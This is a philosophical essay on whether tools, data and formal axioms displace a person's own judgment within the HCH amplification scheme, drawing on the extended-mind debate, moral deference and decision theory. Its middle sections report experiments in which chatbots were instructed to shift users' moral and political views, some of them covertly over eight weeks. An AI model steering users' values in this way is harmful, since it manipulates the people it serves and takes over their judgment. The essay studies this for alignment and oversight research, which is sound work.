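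In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. They think the real question is when a person and a tool form a single thinking system, and they answer that this happens only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. An HCH tree does something like this if a copy who finds a bad forecast traces the answers that used it and withdraws them.

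HCH doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. If Adams and Aizawa are right, every tool is outside Hugh's mind, but so are rivers and street signs. A person's decision to visit a museum is still their own even though the city numbered the street. The second premise would follow only if everything outside the mind took over the judgments it contributed to.

### Proofs that nobody can read through

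John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even experts defer most of the time. His example was a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to trust the others for most of it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He also thought it is sometimes irrational to insist on thinking for oneself.

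The Hugh at the top of a tree is in the same position, since he accepts answers from his copies without seeing most of their work. He has more reason to trust their intentions than a physicist has to trust those of ninety-eight colleagues, but less reason to trust their competence, because they started out knowing only what he knows.

In Hardwig's example, somebody has each part of the evidence. That stopped being true of some proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border differ. Their proof needed a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations, which took more than a thousand hours. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always expected to be able to survey a proof, going through it from beginning to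 end. Nobody could survey this one, so he held that belief in the theorem rests partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have about Simon, but Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon.

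Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Someone working through a long proof on paper relies on memory for the early pages, but that doesn't make the proof an experiment on her memory. Burge argued that people are also entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement can extend to a computer's results.

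Neither view gives any support to the second premise. On both, people can know the theorem, and nobody thinks that it expresses the outlook of Appel, Haken or their computer. The content did come from the tool, in the sense that no person worked it out in full, but Hugh had no rival opinion about maps for it to displace. (Whether to accept the axioms behind a proof is a different matter.)

Hugh loses understanding when he defers. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could harm the search for new ideas. On their account, a solution traditionally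 leads to years of talks, discussions and simplifications, ideally ending in a textbook that students can follow. An AI system's proof still needs mathematicians willing to do that work.

Others had made related points before the 25 medalists did. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston: "What we are producing is human understanding." Akshay Venkatesh, a medalist who was not among the 25, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of it.

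Timothy Gowers, another medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explained that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand. He said the letter could be read as treating temperaments like his as wrong. In the first of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians already invoke theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. In the second response, Levent Doğan accepted the distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why, but complained that universities had spent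 decades rewarding people for producing papers and were now blaming machines for being good at it.

Nguyen's point seems right for theorems in HCH. A copy of Hugh who needs a lemma can take it from a proof checker, just as he might take it from a journal. But someone who understands an answer can also tell when it has stopped applying. Suppose a model predicts a flood every ten years, and then a new reservoir is built upstream. Hugh will see that the reservoir changes the forecast if he knows why the model made it, but will go on using the old number if that is all he has.

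### Deferring about right and wrong

Most people find it stranger to defer on a moral question than on a flood forecast. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagined an app that answers moral questions correctly. Its owner can look up whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Something seems to be missing even if he knows that the app is reliable, and Howell located the problem in virtue. A good person's moral beliefs fit with their feelings, motives and habits, but a verdict from an app comes without any of these.

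Alison Hills put more weight on understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral questions, and asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor believes this, and Hills allows that she may even know it. But she doesn't understand why it is wrong. For Hills, that would mean being able to follow and give an explanation and to draw the right conclusion in similar cases. If someone offered Eleanor a leather coat, she would have to phone her friend again. Hills also argued that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't grasp those reasons.

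In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defended deference by considering the people a mistake would hurt. Suppose Hugh decides seven in ten cases like the flood wall correctly by himself, and would decide nine in ten correctly by deferring. Over a hundred such cases, he would make twenty more wrong decisions by thinking for himself, and the damage would be to other people's houses. Enoch thinks someone who may harm others should reduce the risk of wronging them, even if he gives up some moral understanding to do so. If Hugh refuses to defer, he seems to care more about his own part in the decision than about the forty households.

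This is a good argument about what Hugh should do, but it doesn't make the answer his own. "Nine in ten correct" assumes an answer that is correct regardless of what Hugh would conclude. If HCH is supposed to define Hugh's enlightened judgment, the adviser's success at finding that answer is irrelevant. It's also unclear how anyone would measure that success. Enoch can be right that the town should follow the app even if the third premise is also right that the app's verdict isn't what Hugh would think after reflection.

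Hills's objection is weaker against deferring to a copy of Hugh than against deferring to Google Morals. If a copy three levels down works out why the marsh matters and sends up only "the marsh matters a great deal", the Hugh at the top is in Eleanor's position, but a mind just like his has the understanding he lacks, and he can ask for it. If the answer came from Google Morals, no copy would have that understanding, so he couldn't get it by asking another Hugh. Deferring to a copy is more like trusting a conclusion one reached last year and can no longer reconstruct, which few people would call someone else's judgment.

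### Two designs for a moral adviser

Designers of moral advisers have tried to avoid Eleanor's problem by having the user do more of the work. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that asks users for their moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts, and recommends the option that best fits those criteria. They modelled it on the ideal observer of moral philosophy, a perfectly informed and impartial judge, except that the values come from the user. The adviser would make up for the bias and lack of information or time that often keep people from acting on their principles.

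Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), objected that this leaves the user too passive, because the machine does the reasoning once it has the criteria. Their proposed assistant would instead ask what the user means by a word, whether the facts support a claim and whether the conclusion follows, and it would leave the verdict to the user.

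The flood wall example shows how the first design can go wrong. Hugh tells the adviser that he cares about people's homes and about wildlife. To recommend anything, the adviser has to decide how much marsh is worth one dry house, which Hugh hasn't told it. If it shows him the figure it used, he can object, so his reliance is checked. If it only replies "build", he has deferred to it on the part that required his judgment, even though he supplied every criterion.

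With the Socratic assistant, Hugh has to state the trade-off himself, so it is harder for the machine to make the decision without his noticing. The assistant can still influence him through its choice of questions. If it asks twenty questions about frightened children in flooded bedrooms and one about herons, he will probably choose the wall. Even so, this design fits HCH better, because other copies can read the list of questions and see that it is lopsided, whereas they cannot inspect an unstated exchange rate.

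People sometimes use AI systems in neither of these ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a pattern in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter on personal choices such as spending, dating and careers. These conversations ranged from about ten messages to more than two hundred. Users asked whether something was okay, and the AI told them what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values. Users often adopted the AI's standards as their own.

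### How far people follow the advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, each participant read a short argument by ChatGPT, which had argued for both sides when the researchers asked it repeatedly. Judgments moved towards whichever argument people had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that people lie more for money after reading AI advice that encourages dishonesty.

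These effects are surprising because people usually give advice little weight. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) notes that earlier research put this weight at about 20 to 30%. If Hugh valued the marsh at 100 and an adviser valued it at 200, he would typically move to between 120 and 130.

Two small studies from 2026 looked at moral judgment more closely. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's test of whether a participant will go along with a group's wrong answers. In this version, 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted common moral norms. The answers came from a human majority, an AI model that answered briefly, or one that also explained its choices. The model that explained its choices swayed people about as much as the human majority did.

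In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a neutral one. The instructed chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient, with effects between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, which grew to between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. The neutral chatbot did not shift judgments, though participants rated the two as equally likable and convincing. The exact sizes are uncertain with 53 people, but it matters more here that the chatbot could shift judgments in both directions. Participants started with the same values whichever way the chatbot pushed, so whoever wrote its instructions determined the direction of the change.

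It is less clear that people persuaded by AI-written political messages were deferring to the AI, since the source may not have mattered much. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by either an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference, although most people believed it. In the experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, however, people were more willing to hear the opposing side when they thought the messenger was an AI. In neither case does the AI label seem to have given the message special authority, and participants seem to have responded largely to the arguments.

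Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, would count that as persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, rather than manipulation, which works by deception. But inspecting those reasons is a weak safeguard if somebody else chose which reasons they see.

The most informative experiment on this is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they split the participants at random. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot throughout.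 A further group used the unmodified chatbot and ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved attitudes towards basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 percentage point (not distinguishable from zero) and 21 points. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. This rarity does not fully explain the gap, because the researchers estimate that people who did receive the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

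Participants with the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But in the open conversation, people could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their attitudes moved ten times as far. Knowing that a tool is arguing a case evidently doesn't stop it from persuading people. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the open conversation, so we don't know how long that shift lasts. An earlier test on the same platform, in which people discussed social media with a slanted chatbot, found an effect of 0.168 that had fallen to 0.101 after three weeks.

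This is fairly reassuring for voters, as few of them discuss policy with a chatbot for long. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws the same contrast between daily life and the laboratory. In the laboratory, across nearly 20,000 conversations, AI systems moved people about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But a tree of Hughs is much closer to laboratory conditions. A copy who consults an AI model about the flood wall spends the whole conversation on that subject, and may have days for it. How far he moves also depends on which model he uses. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

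Some shifts make a person less sure of an opinion without replacing it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. If Hugh only became less sure, he could ask more copies of himself, which is how the tree is supposed to work.

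### Where the second premise holds

The second premise is false for ordinary use, and it is false or doesn't apply when Hugh relies on a tool he has tested. When he defers on a matter of fact, such as the flood frequency, the tool does supply content, but only content that his values would not have determined anyway.

The premise is true when he defers on how much things matter, as he did when he relayed an AI model's case for building the wall. It makes little difference whether he had good reason to trust the model or whether Enoch might advise him to follow it.

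The persuasion experiments add a case that the division into use, reliance and deference does not cover. A copy who reads a one-sided argument, understands it and agrees has not deferred, since he can explain his conclusion and apply it to new cases, as Hills requires. But if the same model, given opposite instructions, would have convinced him of the opposite, then the instructions determined his conclusion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, both away from their initial positions.

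A tree can test whether Hugh's answer depends on which side he hears first, which a single voter can't easily do. It can give one copy of Hugh the case for the wall and another the case against, and have a third who has read neither compare their reports. If the first two still disagree after exchanging arguments, the order does affect his answer, and he doesn't yet have a settled judgment for a tool to displace.

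Hugh might also decide, after thinking about it, that an ecologist understands the worth of a marsh better than he does, and want her valuation to replace his. Under the premise, the content is then attributed to the ecologist and to Hugh, who chose her. His decision to trust her is his own judgment, but her figure for the marsh is not, and he may be unable to say whether he would have reached it himself.

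## Data: whether facts about the world change whose standard it is

Besides giving Hugh her valuation of the marsh, the ecologist can tell him which birds breed there, how many there are and whether they could nest anywhere else. If he takes these facts from her and decides for himself how much the birds matter, the judgment seems to remain his. A defender of HCH can likewise argue that every measurement, survey and database is a tool that supplies facts, while the values still come from people.

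In decision theory, you assess an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Data supplies the probabilities and Hugh supplies the values. If the forty houses flood every ten years, there would be 200 home floodings over fifty years. If they flood every five hundred years, there would be four on average. Suppose Hugh would give up the marsh only if the wall prevented at least 50 home floodings. He would build it in the first case but not the second, with the same exchange rate in both. Anna would give up the marsh only to prevent at least 300, so she wouldn't build the wall in either case.

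The standard is still Hugh's if learning facts about the world doesn't change his values and if the facts are described in terms those values apply to, but neither condition is guaranteed.

Christiano drew the line between facts and judgment in much the same place. He said considered judgment can't determine the exact weight of Mars, unless the person already knows enough to work it out or can collect the evidence in a few days. He counted very complex computations as another kind of empirical fact. He doubted that this limit was a drawback, because the machine he had in mind would use considered judgment to decide what to do, and the right decision may be to run an experiment. One could stipulate that Hugh knows the result of every possible experiment, but the machine would still have to run the experiments before it could act on their results.

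The tree's answer might therefore be that the town should put a gauge in the river and wait two years. If the yearly chance of a flood is one in ten, waiting carries a 19% chance of at least one flood, and Hugh has to make the value judgment that a better forecast is worth that risk. So a standard can be entirely his even if it lacks many facts.

The question is harder when Hugh lacks an experience. He has never lived through a flood, and if his answer is "spend a winter in a flooded house, then decide", that winter may change him, whereas Christiano's definition holds the person fixed. Philosophers of value have argued for decades about whether the changed Hugh would be a better judge of what the original Hugh should want.

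### Information as the idealization

Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. In Richard Brandt's detailed 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the available information. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. It excludes praise, blame and the speaker's prestige, so that only information can change a person's desires. A designer could use this procedure almost unchanged as the specification for a database in HCH.

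In the 1980s, Peter Railton added a second role, that of adviser. On his theory, a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual, ignorant self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the sick Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie advises the sick one, roughly as the tree advises Hugh.

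*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) offers a reason to think that more facts would leave Lonnie's desires his own. It replies to David Enoch, who doubted that subjectivist theories could justify idealizing at all. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. He compares idealization to a careful taste test. The testers can cleanse your palate between ice creams and vary the order without any view about which flavour ought to win. If Sobel is right, a Hugh who learns what a flooded house is like moves closer to his own view, and data makes HCH's answers more his.

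Sobel's "facts", however, include an accurate impression of what it would be like to live through an option, and a database holds only descriptions. Several critics of full-information theories, including Sobel, had already seen problems with this.

David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that these representations may move a person differently. Hugh could read that the chance of a flood is 10% a year, or that the chance of at least one flood in ten years is 65%, which is the same forecast. He could also watch a film of a family carrying wet mattresses into the street. All of these are accurate, so an instruction to "show him the facts" doesn't specify which one to use. In HCH, whoever formats the data has some influence over the answer even if every number is right. If copies who saw different formats still disagree after comparing notes, they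 have no unformatted version of the facts with which to settle the disagreement.

Connie Rosati and Sobel, writing separately in the mid-1990s, doubted that one person could take in everything the theory requires. In Sobel's example, someone who has already sampled a hundred possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Rosati argued that what we can appreciate about a life depends on our own traits, so a person able to appreciate every possible life may no longer be the person whose good is in question.

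HCH handles the first-kiss problem surprisingly well, because one copy of Hugh can spend his few days by the marsh and another in a flooded house without either experience spoiling the other. Comparing the experiences is harder. The Hugh who does so has had at most one of them, and for the other he has a file that may record only that it was dreadful. HCH also does not answer Rosati's objection, since every copy has Hugh's temperament. If birds bore Hugh, they will bore all his copies, however much footage of herons the copies watch.

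A mind with full information might also be nothing like the person it came from. In a 2021 essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This creature would rather fill the world with light bouncing off tiny mirrors than with happy puppies, and can't explain the appeal to the original Joe. Christiano's standard requires much less. Each deliberator is still an ordinary man with a few days and whatever evidence people have gathered, so Hugh can at least recognise his advisers. But the standard therefore depends on which facts people happen to have gathered.

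### Eight people who could be wrong

Carlsmith's essay begins with eight characters who seem to be mistaken about what to value. They make a good test of the division of labour, because by his account only Alfred is making a plain factual mistake. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot that mischievous aliens built. Alfred can learn this and stop worrying about Doggo without changing any of his deeper values. Hugh would be in the same position if he wanted to save the marsh for its bitterns and a survey found that the birds had left years ago.

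Data could help Betty and Cindy, but only up to a point. Betty is passionate about a cause and doesn't realise that she mainly wants to impress her friend Beatrice. She might learn this from a diary of what she did while Beatrice was abroad. Carlsmith supposes that she would then reject her feelings, but people often join a cause because of a friend and later care about it for its own sake. Cindy wants to raise average well-being, and she could use a program to see what that implies. If ten people have lives at −100 and ten more arrive with lives at −50, the average rises to −75, so by her theory the additional misery is an improvement. In Carlsmith's example, she switches to total well-being, which falls from −1,000 to −1,500. But maximizing the total can favour an enormous population with barely tolerable lives over a small and happy one, and she can't calculate which implication to accept.

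Denny and Ernesto already know the facts. Denny could save several lives by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand, which he can't face doing. If he could reflect calmly, he would want himself to do it. Idealization here means preferring a vivid state of mind to a dull one, or a calm one to a terrified one. Sobel might say that Denny doesn't yet know what saving a life is like. In that case, Denny should also imagine the piano as vividly as he can.

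The remaining characters have conflicting attitudes. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays $10 each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers, she is $30 poorer every time she returns to her original ticket. Seeing her bank statement might lead her to drop one of the preferences, and in Carlsmith's example she ends up ranking New York first. Had she dropped a different one, she would have ranked San Francisco or Los Angeles first, and the bank statement gives her no reason to choose one ranking over the others.

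Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally. If forced, he would give up the last belief. Someone else with the same information would give up the belief that buying the suit is fine. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Idealizers usually side with the wish, although both are desires.

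So in seven cases, the correction partly involves choosing among attitudes. This doesn't harm HCH as long as a copy of Hugh makes the choice. But software that "cleaned" Francene's preferences by deleting the weakest would have made that choice for her, and so determined her holiday plans.

It can also be hard to separate Hugh's factual beliefs from his values using only his verdicts. If he approves the wall when the forecast is 200 flooded homes, he apparently values the marsh at less than 200 floodings, but if he privately expects only 60, he must value it at less than 60. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study this problem in systems that learn values from human feedback. Such a system needs a model of what the evaluator believes, and they characterize when the values remain ambiguous even with that model. In HCH, one can at least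 ask Hugh to write down the forecast he used.

### Learning the prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a more exact way to rely mostly on data while people keep control of how to interpret it. A prior is what someone considers likely before seeing the evidence. A neural network has something similar, because its design and training make it more likely to learn some patterns than others, and these may not be the ones a person would favour.

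Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simpler version under the name imitative generalization. Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In a new, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photos may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", which works until the snow melts. A person who had never heard of huskies would find it more plausible that the word means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. But there may be too many photos and breeds for anyone to study, so a machine has to search for the lessons on people's behalf:

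1. The machine proposes a text, *z*, containing background knowledge, such as a guide to dog breeds.
2. People rate how plausible *z* is in itself, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. People look at individual labelled photos and, taking *z* as true, estimate how probable each label is. Another model learns to imitate these estimates.
4. The machine searches for the *z* with the highest score: log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *x* is a photo and *y* its correct label.
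5. People use the winning text, *z*\*, to label a random sample of the new photos. A network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The network in the last step trains on a random sample of the photos it has to label, so it never has to generalize from snow to grass. People make that generalization when they apply *z*\*.

The score determines how much the human prior counts. Suppose people give the wolf-like-dog text a prior probability of 1 in 10 and the white-pixel text 1 in 10,000. If both texts lead people to assign 90% to the correct label on each of 100 photos, the photos favor neither, and the wolf-like-dog text wins by a factor of 1,000. If the white-pixel text instead leads people to assign 98%, it gains a factor of about 5,000 and wins by five to one. Enough data will outweigh almost anyone's sense of what is plausible. The prior decides between texts that fit the data about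 equally well and lead to different predictions only on new cases.

This is reassuring for forecasts, because Hugh and Anna may start with different hunches about the river but should arrive at nearly the same flood frequency if the record is long enough. Christiano compared the person in this scheme to a programming language and *z* to a program in it. Nearly all the content of *z*\* may come from the data, as we would expect from the second premise, but people still judge it in their own terms.

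Whether the data can change whose standard Hugh applies depends on what the labels record. If they record floods, a sentence about how much a marsh is worth won't help predict them, so the choice between such sentences depends only on people's ratings. But if they record ten thousand past planning decisions, the sentence "marshes are worth very little" may be included in *z*\* because it predicts what councils did. Hugh would then be reading a fact about councils stated as a valuation, and if he took it as true, as the procedure requires, he would be applying the councils' standard.

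Researchers have tried parts of this on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fits a prior over hypotheses in ordinary language to human judgments, without asking participants to state any hypotheses. The learned prior belongs to the people who supplied the judgments.

Imitating one person's careful thinking has proved difficult. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities or assessed politicians' claims, giving a quick answer first and revising it over several minutes. The slow answers were more accurate, though by less than the researchers had expected, and differences between individuals were hard to distinguish from noise. Evans and colleagues warn that the dataset has serious flaws.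 It also contains only questions with factual answers, which we would expect Hugh and Anna to answer similarly, so it can't show whether a program could tell their judgments about the marsh apart.

### When nobody can read all of *z*

A guide to dog breeds fits in a few pages, but to compete with a network trained directly on the data, *z* might have to be a library, or a text of trillions of words that nobody writes out in full. Christiano suggested that a second model could produce any passage on request, while debaters or a tree of copies looked up the parts they needed. Making one prediction from such a *z* may be manageable, since identifying a dog requires only the pages about similar dogs.

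Rating the whole library is much harder, as *notes on learning the prior* explains in a discussion of later work by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. If a library contained a thousand independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 4 in 100,000. Real statements overlap and support one another, so a rater has to know how they fit together. Copies who see only a few at a time may not be able to find out.

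An example with a four-sided die, slightly tightened from one in *notes on learning the prior*, shows why. Suppose the claims are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 2 or 3". Each has a probability of one half, and any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three can't be true at once. If the last claim is replaced with "the roll is 1 or 4", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three are true when the die lands on 1. A tree of Hughs who each checked at most two claims would therefore send up identical reports about a possible library and an impossible one. Giovanni's beliefs about suits and children are like the impossible library, because any two are compatible but all three together are not.

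Barnes considered making *z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do, instead of a text. A note might identify a neuron that detects dogs' ears, but the notes could be wrong. If someone labeled a snow detector "husky", it would do as well on the original photos as a real husky detector, so people would have to notice that ears, tail and coat don't affect it. Christiano later came to think that *z* would probably have to resemble the trained network itself, so people would have to interpret a network instead of reading written lessons.

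The model that predicts best may not contain people's own concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will record. They model human knowledge as a Bayes net, a set of variables such as "diamond" and "robber" with probabilities linking them. Imitative generalization is meant to improve this net while keeping the familiar variables. In the worst case, the net that predicts best contains none of them. People could use it to forecast the footage perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

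The town could have the same trouble with a system that predicted every gauge reading and satellite image but had no variable for a house or a heron. Hugh's exchange rate would have nothing to apply to until somebody worked out which patterns in the system corresponded to flooded homes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compared this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe. They thought the right correspondence might seem obvious once found, but they couldn't say in general how people would recognise it, and they concluded that this left them back where they started.

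Researchers are still working on how to train an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly about things the person asking can't observe. Friedl (2026) defines this problem formally. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, and no method did reliably well on all three challenges. Anthropic researchers have had some success training one model to describe another's internal activity in plain text. They reward descriptions from which a third model can reconstruct that activity. The reward doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, though the researchers found them informative.

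Honest translation would be enough for "house", since everyone agrees on what one is. "The marsh" is harder. Suppose the system forecasts that, behind the wall, pumps would keep the ground wet and most of the birds would stay, but the channels the tides cut over centuries would silt up. Hugh can learn all of this from data. But whether it would still be the marsh he wanted to protect depends on what he cared about in it, which he may never have had to decide.

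## Formal systems: whether axioms replace judgment or put questions to it

Hugh may find out what he cared about in the marsh only when he notices that two of his judgments about it conflict. Formal theories are good at exposing such conflicts. They start from axioms, which are general rules about how judgments must fit together, and derive what follows. They don't forecast floods or count birds, so nobody can defend them as a source of facts. If Hugh changes his judgments to fit a theory, the new judgments may belong to whoever wrote the axioms. Or the axioms may only have shown him that he had a choice, which he then made himself.

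### How Savage revised his choices

The best-known case comes from a conference in Paris in May 1952. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, was there to present his axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what happened next. Allais stated the gambles as probabilities. Savage later rewrote them as a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in dollars:

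| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, so it seems unwise to take even a 1% risk of winning nothing. In the second pair you will probably win nothing either way, so a 10% chance of winning looks much the same as an 11% chance, and the larger prize is more attractive.

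These preferences are incompatible with expected utility, which adds up the values of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let $0 have a value of 0, $500,000 a value of 1, and $2,500,000 a value of *v*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*v*, so *v* must be less than 1.1. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10*v* > 0.11, so *v* must also be more than 1.1, which is impossible.

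The conflict comes from the independence axiom. Suppose you prefer one lottery to another, and someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third lottery. According to the axiom, your preference should stay as it was. Here the shared part is tickets 12 to 100. Gambles 1 and 2 both pay $500,000 on those tickets, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing. If you cover up that column, the two choices are identical. (Savage's own axiom was a close relative that concerned events instead of probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that people at the conference often overlooked the difference.)

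Savage in effect covered up the column by asking himself whether he would sell a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would keep the gift. He therefore still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt the attraction of his first answers.

Once Savage accepted the axiom, he had to change one of his two choices, but his own taste determined which. Someone keener on gambling would have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The axiom reduces both choices to one question, whether the larger fortune is worth more than 1.1 times as much to you as the smaller one, but doesn't settle it. Francene also had to choose which preference to drop, and Dietrich and colleagues make this point against economists who want to correct people's mistakes for them.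 Software that fitted a utility function to Hugh's choices would have to pick a value for *v*, and if it didn't show him that value, it would be replacing his judgment.

The axiom does have some content of its own, because anyone who accepts it agrees that tickets 12 to 100 don't matter. Allais rejected this. Mongin stresses that Allais offered his example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and that economists only later came to treat it mainly as evidence about how people do choose. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably give weight to certainty itself. He also suggested that an 11% chance of a prize may not mean the same thing when the other 89 chances pay a fortune as when they pay nothing. Savage's table of the same gambles favours his side, because it puts those 89 chances in a separate column and so makes this possibility easy to miss.

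### Whether other people side with the axiom

Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how other people would respond. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 participants choices like Allais's, showed each of them an argument against the choices they had made, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards, but the sample was small and no money was at stake.

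Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the axiom and 87 followed it. Those who had broken it read Savage's argument, and 32 of the 60 then followed it. Those who had followed it read Allais's argument, and 33 of the 87 then broke it, nearly all in the way Allais recommended. About 41% of people broke the axiom both before and after reading the arguments.

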